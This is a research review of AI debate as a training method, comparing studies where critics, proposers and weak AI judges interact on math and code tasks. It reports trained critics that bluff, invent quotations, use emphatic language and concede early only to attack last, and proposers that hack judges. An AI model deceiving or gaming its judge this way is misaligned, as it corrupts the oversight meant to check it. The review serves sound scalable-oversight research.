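Length is a common problem in reinforcement learning, not only in debate. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), whose "critic" is a model that predicts rewards and not a debater, notes that many training recipes include length penalties for this reason. It adds that a model can exploit any remaining link between length and reward, whether the reward favours long answers or short ones. But when Anthropic trained debaters in 2023 with no limit on quotations, the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant.

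In the main runs, the critic's instructions set a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. The limit covered only the critic's visible text, not its private reasoning or the proposer's solution.

This unequal treatment can be justified because the critic sees a finished solution and can tailor its attack, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any attack. A word limit on the critic offsets this advantage, somewhat like the komi that Irving and colleagues suggested for speaking order.

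With the handicap, critics no longer won almost every debate. Training went similarly at all three limits and reached similar peak accuracy. In these runs, restraining the critic clearly did more good than harm.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the word limit has a drawback, because some errors are too subtle to explain in 150 words, and a critic that can't explain an error may let a wrong answer through. They did not measure how often this happens, but it was probably uncommon, since the 50-word critics did not do noticeably worse than the 150-word ones. Contest solutions are short, though, and 150 words would be much more restrictive for a critic reviewing a long research report or a large program.

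Under the word limit, critics used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the judge must reject a solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". This fits the prediction that removing one cue leaves the others available. It is less clear that critics used emphasis to replace length, because they were more emphatic at 150 words than at the lower limits. At 150 words they occasionally dominated the debate again, although the proposer's accuracy held steady.

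### A judge with less room to think

The persuasion experiments suggested that judges rely more on cues when they are less able to follow the arguments. To see how debate affects a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. The model knew as much as before but had much less opportunity to use that knowledge, like the students who had to track flashes on a screen while listening to a message.

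Critics trained against this judge learned to bluff. They made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and put their accusations in bold and capitals. Their valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes. The bluffs easily swayed the judge, even though it had the solution and could have checked the quotations.

This supports the prediction, but the comparison is imperfect because each critic had learned to beat its own judge, so the standard and weakened judges evaluated different critiques. Showing both judges the same bluffs would reveal how much more the weakened one relied on them.

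Kenton and colleagues then added a rebuttal, in which the proposer answered the critic before the judge decided. With the weakened judge, the MCC held up best in debates with a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone and worst with no critic, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal made the proposer almost as accurate as training with the standard judge and a critique alone. Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal, probably because its verdicts were already holding up.

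Unlike the debaters in the detective stories, the proposer could now answer its opponent's rhetoric. It also learned to use bold, capitals and accusations in its rebuttals, but the judge went back to discussing mathematical details in its short verdicts.

Defenders of debate could see this as cues cancelling once both sides use them. But a rebuttal also gives the proposer the last word, which might offset a judge that had been rejecting too many right answers. That alone could raise the MCC, even if the rebuttals exposed no bluffs. Researchers can't reverse the order of the critique and the rebuttal, but to test this they could compare real rebuttals with empty ones that only repeat the original answer.

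Other work suggests that a rebuttal's value depends on the task. The research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N, a substitute for training that needs less compute. This method generates many versions of each turn and favours those that do best with the judge. The judges gave an immediate verdict with no written reasoning, much like the weakened judge. On 28 questions in three subjects, adding a rebuttal raised the proposer's accuracy on programming problems and abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark, but lowered it on formal proofs.

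Having more text doesn't seem to fully explain the gains on the first two subjects. A proposer with no opponent became more accurate when given a thinking budget as long as the longest debate, but debate improved accuracy more. On formal proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that in experiments without training, most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

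The two groups disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment found that favouring the most effective critiques barely changed accuracy compared with using ordinary ones. Both could be right, because Best-of-N applies fairly mild pressure to the proposer, while a full training run gives it far more time to find what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment raises this possibility itself and says its sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from stronger critics.

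### Comparing two solutions

Kenton and colleagues also tried to reduce hacking without a critic. In one version, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem, and the one it preferred earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. They hoped a correct solution would make the faults in a wrong one easier to see. Instead, the proposer hacked the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

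Suppose 70% of solutions are right and the two solutions in a pair are independent. Both will be right in 49% of pairs and both wrong in 9%, so in 58% of pairs the judge has to choose a winner on some basis other than whether the final answer is right. The share is probably higher in real pairs, because some problems are easier than others.

This counts against the argument that credibility cues cancel between copies of one model. Both solutions came from the same model, so neither had a lasting advantage in style. But individual solutions still differed, and training reinforced whichever differences helped a solution win. Neither side could criticise the other, so the comparison was not a debate. It was also a preliminary run without held-out problems.

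In another attempt, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps, each with a character limit. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the formatting rules distracted the model from the mathematics. Length limits helped when they restrained a critic that was winning too often, but they don't seem to be a general fix for hacking.

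### Rewarding critics for the truth

Ordinary critics are rewarded for attacking every answer. An obvious alternative is to reward them for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this, using the answer key to determine the correct verdict and keeping the proposer frozen so that only the critic learned. The critic had to support right answers as well as refute wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

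The critic could recognise errors. When Kenton and colleagues ran a parallel experiment that rewarded the same model simply for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well. It had more trouble getting the judge to agree, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent to give the critic a clear signal or too unlikely to change its initial judgement. The researchers left the cause to future work.

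If an honest critic guided by the answer key improves slowly, a critic without the key may find it easier to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The two experiments used different rewards, so their learning curves aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests a limit on how much better critics alone can improve debate.

The proposer can still learn from a dishonest critic. In another test with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. Throughout training, the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them. Yet the proposer stopped following its instructions, and its peak accuracy roughly matched that of a debate with ordinary instructions. Apparently, it was still easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. A model that had acquired the aim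 of deceiving from training rather than from a prompt might be harder to correct.

### How far the results extend beyond mathematics

Contest mathematics suits debate in some respects, because a judge can check a solution line by line and the final answer is either right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect that on questions of value or taste, a judge would find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk. This is consistent with the prediction that cues sway even careful judges when the arguments are ambiguous.

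Google DeepMind's version of the task was harder than it needed to be in one respect, though, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct rather than whether the reasoning was sound. A flawed solution can still reach the right answer, so a critic who exposes a real error hasn't shown that the answer is wrong. The judge may then have to work out the answer alone, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

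The judge and the debaters also had similar designs and training. A person judging a far more capable system might make different kinds of mistakes. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make the similarity realistic.

Citations hardly featured in these debates, partly because the judge was instructed to reject any solution that relied on an advanced published result without proving it. The judge was also warned that the proposer might cite results that don't exist. Contest problems rarely require advanced results, so the rule does little to hinder an honest proposer. In medicine or history, however, a debater can't prove everything from first principles, and a judge who rejected every unproved source would have almost no evidence left to consider.

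## Emotive critics and the advantage of speaking last

In Google DeepMind's early runs, critics won by writing longer critiques until a word limit stopped them. The critics that Wells and colleagues trained won with harsh, emotive attacks instead, often on correct solutions. The judge's verdicts got worse during training, yet the proposer kept getting better at mathematics. If proposers reliably improve even as the judge gets worse, developers could tolerate a fair amount of judge hacking, so it matters how this happens and when it would stop happening.

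### Critics that agreed first and attacked last

Wells and colleagues used one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, as both proposer and critic. The questions were harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, in some runs and an untrained copy of Qwen in others.

The two-turn version has only a solution and a critique. The four-turn version adds a rebuttal from the proposer and a final reply from the critic, so the critic speaks last in both. For comparison, Wells and colleagues also trained one proposer with no critic and another directly on the correct answers.

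With Llama as the judge, the proposer learned least without a critic and most from the correct answers, with both versions of debate in between. With Qwen as the judge, the differences largely disappeared, because Qwen already distinguished right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start and a critic had little to add.

After about 50 training steps, Llama's accuracy as a judge of four-turn debates dropped sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened to Qwen, but more gradually. Wells and colleagues read the transcripts and found that critics had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, whether or not it contained an error. In the four-turn debates, critics had also learned to call the solution correct in the first critique, which left the proposer nothing to rebut, and then declare it wrong in the final reply, when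 the proposer could no longer answer.

Wells and colleagues think the emotive language swayed the weak judge. That is plausible, but the transcripts don't separate the effect of the tone from that of the complaint itself. A typical complaint was that the solution fell short of a complete proof, which can be true of a correct solution to a problem that asks only for a number. Wells and colleagues also aren't sure they defined the judge's three possible verdicts well, so an unclear standard may explain some of the rejections. Researchers could isolate the effect of tone by rewriting the critiques in flat language, keeping every claim, and counting how many verdicts change. The result isn't obvious. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, an emotional tone counted against the answer that used it, though an angry attack on someone else's answer may work differently.

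There are other reasons for caution. The published curves come from a single random seed, although Wells and colleagues say their other runs looked similar. They also put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen had nearly mastered these problems before training, and think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. So some of the rise in accuracy may come from the proposer learning to solve familiar problems with fewer tokens.

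### How accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

As in the runs by Lyu and colleagues, training makes eight attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. A judge that rejects nearly everything lowers the average, but right answers can still score above it. The table uses invented acceptance rates for a proposer that is right 60% of the time.

| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | Effect on the proposer |
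|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic hasn't yet learned to attack everything | 90% | 30% | 82% | Learns quickly |
| The critic attacks everything and usually wins | 20% | 5% | 50% | Learns slowly |
| The critic wins almost every debate | 2% | 2% | 40% | Learns nothing |
| The proposer makes wrong answers more persuasive than right ones | 60% | 65% | 50% | Gets worse |

When the critic usually wins, the proposer's average reward is only 0.14, but right answers earn 0.20 on average and wrong ones 0.05, so training still favours right answers. A judge fooled by a persuasive proposer can have the same 50% accuracy and yet train the proposer to give wrong answers. Which answers training favours depends on the difference between the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers, and the judge's accuracy is a poor guide to that difference.

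*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for a simplified model of a similar training method. Accuracy rises if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, stays the same if it accepts both equally often, and falls if it accepts wrong answers more often. The researchers then trained a small model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy switched between rising and falling where the theory predicted. On this account, as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, its errors affect how fast the proposer learns but not its final accuracy.

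The speed of learning still matters, because developers have to stop training at some point. If the judge gives all eight attempts the same verdict, the proposer learns nothing from that problem. If the attempts were independent, this would happen on about 4% of problems before the critic learns to attack everything, and on about 30% once it usually wins. Brown, Kirch and colleagues saw learning slow down in an experiment that first taught a model to accept false claims about health, then trained it to catch them. Catching a false claim was the best policy under every judge they tried, but the less often a judge penalised a missed one, the further the model lagged behind a comparison model at the end of training.

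A more serious problem is that the theory gives every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, but one wrong answer in twenty contains a trick that the judge accepts 80% of the time. If the judge accepts 1% of the other wrong answers, the average for wrong answers is still about 5%, well below the rate for right ones. But the judge accepts answers containing the trick four times as often as right answers, so training would make the trick more common until the gap between the two rates closed.

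Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give some reason to take this seriously. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs and reversed the test results for every attempt in randomly chosen groups. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's final score fell by less than one percentage point, though the true loss could be about three. They also replaced the tests with AI judges. The best score was 0.90 with the real tests, 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge may simply have made more errors, so the comparison doesn't prove that systematic errors caused the lower score. Still, training that tolerates random errors won't necessarily tolerate a weak judge's errors.

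### Is a deceived judge acceptable?

Kenton and colleagues tolerate a lying critic because developers discard its text after training. Arcadia Alignment similarly tolerates a judge that makes mistakes, as long as its verdicts are informative on average. Developers already improve models with imperfect reward models, and a judge that rejects too many good answers is arguably just another one.

Wells and colleagues accept that this could be enough if only the answers matter, but say the judge hacking may be their most important observation. They regard it as a flaw in the rules of the debate, under which the critic's reward never depends on honesty and the critic always speaks last.

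The proposer and critic share one set of weights, so discarding the critic's text doesn't remove what the critic learned. In their post, Kenton and colleagues worry that a coding agent rewarded for tampering with its tests could become generally willing to let the ends justify the means. Rewarding a model for bluffing as a critic seems to raise the same worry. Neither group measured whether the critic's dishonesty carried over to other tasks, so the claim that it does no harm is untested.

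Developers without an answer key could measure the two acceptance rates on similar questions with known answers, which would show the gap between them narrowing before the proposer got worse. This seems a reasonable condition for tolerating a deceived judge, although the test would miss a trick that works only on the harder questions.

### When pleasing the judge lowers accuracy

In an Arcadia Alignment experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 programs for each of ten problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and the researchers selected the programs that a judge rated highest. Without a critic, as they selected more strongly, up to the best of 20, the judge's approval rose but the share of correct programs fell. When a critic attacked each program before the judge rated it, approval fell and accuracy rose. The drop in accuracy without a critic was specific to the task, since selecting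 on the judge's approval alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on ARC-AGI puzzles.

These critics were told never to concede, so hostility alone doesn't make a critic useless. On five of the ten programming problems, choosing the most effective critiques improved accuracy further, and the researchers noticed that those critiques were better at finding a specific case where the program failed.

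One of the examples is less reassuring than it looks. The task is to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree with a given number of equal branches. The proposer's program used a formula that matched the sample answer but was wrong in general. For two branches of length one, the formula gives 6. After reading a weak critique that also gave 6, the judge put the chance that the program was correct at 59%. The estimate fell to zero with a strong critique, which gave 4 as the true value.

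The true value is 5. The walk takes one step to the first tip, one step back and an average of three more to reach the other tip. So the case does refute the program, as Arcadia Alignment reports, but the critic's figure was wrong too. The judge answered in one word with no working and probably didn't check the figure, so a confident false number could just as easily have led it to reject a correct program.

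According to a follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post, most of the benefit of writing many critiques came from averaging the judge's scores across them, and picking the most damaging one added little in most settings. If the same held in training, developers could average the scores from several ordinary critiques and avoid rewarding the harshest. But untrained critics didn't help in Google DeepMind's training runs, and averaging scores across several of their critiques might not help either.

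### Does the last speaker have an advantage?

The ambush suggests that an attack works better when nobody can answer it. But Wells and colleagues didn't test a version where the proposer spoke last, so they can't say how much speaking last helped the critic.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) looked at speaking order more directly. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion before one AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each side spoke three times. In simultaneous debates, neither side saw the other's statement until the round was over. In sequential debates, the second speaker read the first speaker's statement before replying, and spoke last.

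Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates and took turns speaking first. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more. The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates, so speaking order may have affected fewer results.

Some of the second speaker's apparent advantage, however, may come from the position it defended rather than from speaking last. The opening speaker chose its position, and the second speaker had to take the other. Before choosing, the opener read a description of a judge whose values conflicted with opinions the opener had given earlier, and it often picked the side that such a judge would like. But the real judge, Haiku, wasn't instructed to hold those values. The second speaker was therefore often left with the position that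 the models had preferred when asked directly, and Haiku may have preferred it too. Haiku tended to pick the same side of a dilemma whichever models were arguing. Changing which model opens doesn't remove this problem, because the new opener makes the same kind of choice.

Speaking last isn't always an advantage. The human judges in the detective debates favoured the first speaker. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) found a first-speaker advantage among AI models that discuss a question in turn and then vote, with no judge. Accuracy was lower when the strongest of three models spoke after two weaker ones. Later speakers read the earlier answers before giving their own, so an early mistake can spread. A correction for speaking order would therefore need to be measured again for each protocol and kind of judge.

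### Can the rules be repaired?

Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time. This would stop the critic from tailoring its last attack to the proposer's last defence, but it wouldn't stop the ambush. A critic could still agree at first and then attack in its final statement, which the proposer wouldn't see before writing its own. A ban on new objections in the final turn would deal with the ambush more directly, if the judge could enforce it.

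Swapping the speaking order works for debates between two rival answers, but researchers have to rerun the debate with the other side opening. They can't rearrange the existing text because each reply refers to what came before. Averaging the two results is fair to both sides but doesn't restore lost information. For example, if a judge always sides with the last speaker, each debater wins once and every question ends in a tie.

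A critique can't come before the solution it criticises, so the closest equivalent in proposer-critic debates is to end with the proposer's rebuttal. This helped Google DeepMind's weakened judge, but on Arcadia Alignment's formal proofs it lowered accuracy, and the judge accepted more of the proposer's answers. Giving the proposer the last word may simply have shifted the advantage from the critic to the proposer. Adding turns can also slow training. Brown and colleagues taught the same Qwen model to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, then trained it to debate them, and it recovered its accuracy somewhat more slowly in longer debates.

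Wells and colleagues also propose penalising a critic heavily if the proposer can show that its critique is unfounded. This would address the cause of the problem, which is that the critic currently loses nothing by inventing a fault. Giving the critic the milder option of a draw doesn't seem to be enough. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, debate did no better than having no critic.

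However, someone has to decide which critiques are unfounded, and the proposer has an incentive to say they all are. Suppose a critic gains 1 point for winning and loses 3 if the judge rules its critique unfounded. If the judge rules this way on 40% of bluffs and 5% of honest objections, the average penalty is 1.2 points for a bluff and 0.15 for an honest objection, so the critic does better by being honest. If the judge rules this way on 20% of both, the average penalty is 0.6 points for each, which discourages sound criticism as much as bluffing. The penalty works only if the judge can tell real faults from invented ones, and Llama's failure to do so let the harsh critics win.

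## Judges that check a critic's claims and judges that repeat them

A judge can't reliably tell a real fault from an invented one without checking. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal measured how often five AI judges checked claims. Three of them kept testing claims after a critic joined in, and debate improved their verdicts. The other two mostly repeated what the debaters said, and debate made no measurable difference to their verdicts.

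### Five pairings on code and logic

Nobody trained these debaters against the judge, so they had no chance to learn its weaknesses. A proposer wrote an answer, and a critic read it and said whether it agreed and why. Each then wrote two more speeches without seeing the other's speech from the same round. The judge, a weaker model, read everything and decided whether the answer was correct. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, unlike Google DeepMind's critics, which gained reward only when the judge rejected the answer.

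The tasks were 976 programming problems, which hidden tests could check, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from example grids and must use it to produce a new grid with no errors.

In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended the same answer with no critic. Because the proposer had chosen the answer itself, this baseline is harder to beat than consultancy with assigned answers. In one shorter format the judge saw only the answer, and in the other it saw only the answer and the critic's opening.

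Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For right answers, F1 is

2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN have the same meanings as in the MCC formula. Macro-F1 averages this with the same measure for wrong answers. Like the MCC, it exposes blanket approval: a judge that approves everything when 60 answers out of 100 are right scores only 0.375.

Another model, Claude Opus, measured verification by filling in a questionnaire about each verdict in a sample. A judge counted as verifying if it did some of its own work, such as tracing the program on an input or rederiving the puzzle's rule. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that involved such work and the gain in macro-F1, in hundredths, from using debate instead of consultancy.

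| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater, judge | Gain from debate | Verified in consultancy | Verified in debate | Verified with only the critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
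| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points in the bottom two. Where debate helped, the judges approved fewer wrong answers (a fall of 7 to 10 points as a share of all verdicts) and rejected only a few more right ones. Approving fewer wrong answers is the more valuable improvement for training, because approving a wrong answer rewards the mistake.

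A commenter on the researchers' later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, pointed out that macro-F1 can favour whichever format produces a more even mix of approvals and rejections. The researchers replied that this effect could account for only about one of the 14 points in the first pairing. Balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers, rose by almost the same amount (14.3 points). The commenter also objected that a critic who may agree is closer to a grading aid than an opponent. Because these critics could agree, they had little reason to bluff, which limits what the study can show about bluffing.

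### Checking or copying?

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's speech as claims to test. They compared the critic's macro-F1 with the judge's when the judge saw only the answer. The gpt-oss critic scored slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic scored only 0.7 points better.

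Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the study can't separate them. Even a judge that checks claims carefully has little to gain from a critic no better than itself. With a better critic, a judge would improve a great deal by copying the critic's answers without checking them.

The judge may have been copying the critic. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, as it would be if the judge had adopted the critic's opinion. In the later post, Elasky and colleagues write that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping", but their figures suggest something between copying and independent checking. The larger Qwen judge had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. A judge that always copied the critic would have scored 1 and 0. Some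 drop would be expected even without copying, because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions.

The researchers also reran the first pairing with a judge as large as the debaters. With this larger judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.80 when the judge saw only the answer, but barely changed in debate (0.83 to 0.84). Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score in debate seems to depend mainly on how good the critic is. Developers who can use a better judge may get most of the benefit without a debate.

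The verification rates cover only correct verdicts and come from a single AI reviewer whose work no person checked. In the code experiments, each rate is based on 51 to 89 transcripts. Sampling error can't explain gpt-oss's fall from 82% to 31%, but it could explain smaller differences. The rates also don't show whether a judge checked the right thing. The larger Qwen judge verified 99% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, where its macro-F1 was only 0.69.

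### A judge that found a new test and one that invented a line of code

One programming problem asks for a tree with n points. For each point, the solver counts that point and everything below it, and these counts must add up to a given number s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached when all the other points hang directly from the top one. The proposer's program accepted any s of at least n, so it would treat some impossible totals as possible.

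With no critic, the larger Qwen judge reran the examples from the problem statement, added one trivial case and approved the program. In the debate, the critic brought up the lower bound. The judge derived the bound again and made up a test, n = 3 and s = 3, that neither debater had tried. The smallest total for three points is 5, so the judge rejected the program. Copying the critic's calculations would not have been enough, because the critic's opening had made the same kind of error when it marked the program's output as right for a two-point tree with a total of 2, which can't exist.

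The gpt-oss judge wrongly dismissed a critic's objection on a problem where the correct output for n = 0 is 1. The proposer's program prints 4. The critic pointed out that the program fails this case but wrongly said that it prints 0. The judge drew up a table of test cases in which the program has a special rule for n = 0 and prints 1, but the code contains no such rule. The judge then approved the program with 99% confidence. Working through the three-line program by hand would have revealed both the bug and the critic's mistake about the output.

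The second judge's verdict looks much like verification, with a table, worked values and a conclusion, so counting visible checks can mislead a reviewer who doesn't also verify them.

### Rebuttals and the later mathematics results

In the three successful pairings, essentially all of the measurable gain came from the critic's opening speech. The judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of questions. Extra text alone doesn't explain the gain, because adding a second consultant with its own answer didn't match debate on the code problems.

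Rebuttals helped Google DeepMind's weakened judge, whose critics had learned to bluff. The two results are compatible, since a rebuttal is most useful when the critic's claim is false. Elasky and colleagues make no claim about the value of rebuttals in training.

The later post adds three pairings on competition mathematics. The scores are macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
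|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two rows as successes because debate beat consultancy. For gpt-oss, though, the judge did just as well when given only the answer. The proposer's defence of its answer had made the judge worse, and adding a critic only reversed that loss. Developers can leave out the defence, so the answer-only column is the more useful comparison for RLAIF. By that standard, debate helped only the larger Qwen pairing in mathematics.

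In both sets of experiments, each judge came from the same developer as its debaters. A judge may find a related model's arguments easier to follow, but it may also share that model's blind spots. The researchers planned to test pairings across model families.

### Is this elaboration?

The difference between testing a claim and restating it resembles Petty and Cacioppo's distinction between thinking about an argument and being able to repeat it. In their model, people think carefully about an argument only if they are both able and motivated to do so.

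The idea of ability applies reasonably well to AI judges if it means the ability to check claims. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles on its own, but it verified most of its correct verdicts, and debate helped it. Testing whether a proposed rule fits an example grid is easier than finding the rule. Giving a judge less room to reason can also reduce its ability, as with Google DeepMind's weakened judge.

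Motivation is harder to apply to an AI judge. The gpt-oss judge often checked answers in consultancy, so it could check, but it usually stopped when there was a critic. If a person did this, psychologists might say that the critic had reduced their motivation to think. For an AI judge, the nearest equivalents of motivation are the habits it learned in training and the instructions in its prompt. Perhaps a second opinion in the transcript just makes the judge more likely to summarize. The elaboration likelihood model describes this behaviour well enough, but it doesn't explain what causes it.

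Written reasoning is also an unreliable sign of thought. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) swapped irrelevant cues attached to answers, such as dates and education levels, and recorded whether the judge's explanation mentioned them. Explanations rarely did, even when the verdicts changed sharply. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes reasoning models that first evaluated answers independently, then revised their evaluation to agree with a false claim about what most people preferred. People's explanations weren't much better in the detective debates, where Liu and colleagues found that no type of stated reasoning protected judges from the planted rhetoric.

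*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. A mention is also weak evidence that the model used the hint, because the model may bring it up only to reject it. The safest way to test whether a judge relied on a check is to change the material being checked and see whether the verdict changes.

### Instructions, rubrics and longer reasoning

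Telling a judge to check claims may not make it more accurate. Elasky and colleagues had told their judges to trace each program themselves, distrust the proposer's defence, find a concrete failing input before rejecting an answer, and lean towards approval when in doubt. When they removed all four instructions, the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy and hardly changed in debate. About half of the original 14-point gain from debate had therefore come from instructions that made the consultancy baseline worse.

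Telling a judge to look for a counterexample may lead it to invent one, as appears to have happened in one transcript. The proposer and critic both correctly explained why a program worked. The judge overruled them on the grounds that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the preceding line of code prevents this. It then traced the same example twice and got two different wrong outputs.

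For gpt-oss, removing the instructions lowered the scores in every format, partly because the judge produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read. Removing them hardly affected a Qwen judge as large as the debaters. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a study of judges in several languages, concluded that the effects of a prompting strategy depend on which judge is used. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that weaker judges were especially sensitive to changes in wording.

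A rubric replaces a general request with a list of things to check. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), judges without a rubric approved every correct report, but also 75% to 100% of reports that had missed a finding. Judges given six hand-written checks caught every flaw and still approved about 96% of the correct reports. Judges given checks written by a model rejected nearly all the correct reports. Results changed little when the six checks were written as a paragraph instead of a checklist, so the content seems to matter more than the format.

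Longer lists of checks can make a judge too strict. If a correct report has an 80% chance of passing each of 12 independent checks, it has only a 7% chance of passing them all. Someone also has to know what to put on the list, which is difficult when the questions go beyond the supervisor's knowledge.

Criteria can even draw attention to cues. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small judges pairs of summaries with the same content, then padded one summary or made it sound more confident. They compared three procedures:

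- With a direct verdict, either change shifted 4 to 11 percentage points of verdicts towards the altered summary.
- When the judge first reasoned about accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the shift was 8 to 14 points.
- When the judge wrote notes with supporting quotations, could no longer edit them, and had to score the summaries from the notes alone, the shift was at most 2 points.

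Fluency was one of the criteria, so a confident style could easily earn credit. Fixing the notes in advance looks promising, because the judge can't adjust its evidence to fit a preference it forms later. But the judges declared far more ties under this procedure. Although a tie was the right verdict for these summaries, the result doesn't show that the procedure helps a judge find the better of two unequal arguments. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

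More reasoning often helps, though not always. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that turning on a small Qwen judge's thinking mode raised its consistency from 74% to 83% when one answer was longer. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), thinking made models harder to argue out of initially correct answers, by an average of 3.4 points in one comparison and 10.4 in another. But some judges' reasoning led them towards a false majority, and in the experiments on AI graders, persuasive language and a trained policy both misled judges that reasoned first.

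How a judge receives the critic's claims may matter as much as how long it reasons. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) presented the same counterargument either as a user's reply or beside the original answer for neutral evaluation, and all but one of the models gave in more often to the user's reply. This suggests giving the judge both cases to assess and avoiding a format in which the critic seems to be correcting the judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) showed judges a randomly chosen score, presented as an earlier evaluation, and concluded that such scores compromise a judge's independence. A critic's "I disagree" might have a similar effect if the judge reads it before the answer.

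### Solving the problem before reading the debate

A judge could avoid that influence by working out its own answer first. Zhou's judge accepted almost no wrong answers when it did this on problems it could nearly always solve. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested the idea with eleven judges of varying ability. Each judge marked another model's answer using its own earlier answer as a reference. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, this beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that answered more than about half of them correctly. Lin and colleagues caution that the threshold will differ between tasks.

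A judge that starts with a wrong answer will mark down a correct one for disagreeing with it. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) shows how much a wrong reference can distort marking. When recent models marked students' physics answers with a correct solution or none, their average error was about 4% to 12% of the available marks. With a deliberately wrong solution, the error rose to between 29% and 60%, and some correct answers received almost no marks. The models had reason to trust a solution that the examiner supplied, so they might defer less to one of their own. Still, all of them could have noticed that the physics in the supplied solution was wrong.

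Weak judges would face this problem often. Gemini 3 Flash would have started with a wrong answer to seven out of eight puzzles. It did much better when the critic pointed to something it could check. For a judge like this, a specific, testable objection is probably more useful than a demand to solve the whole problem.

### What a test of the second prediction would need

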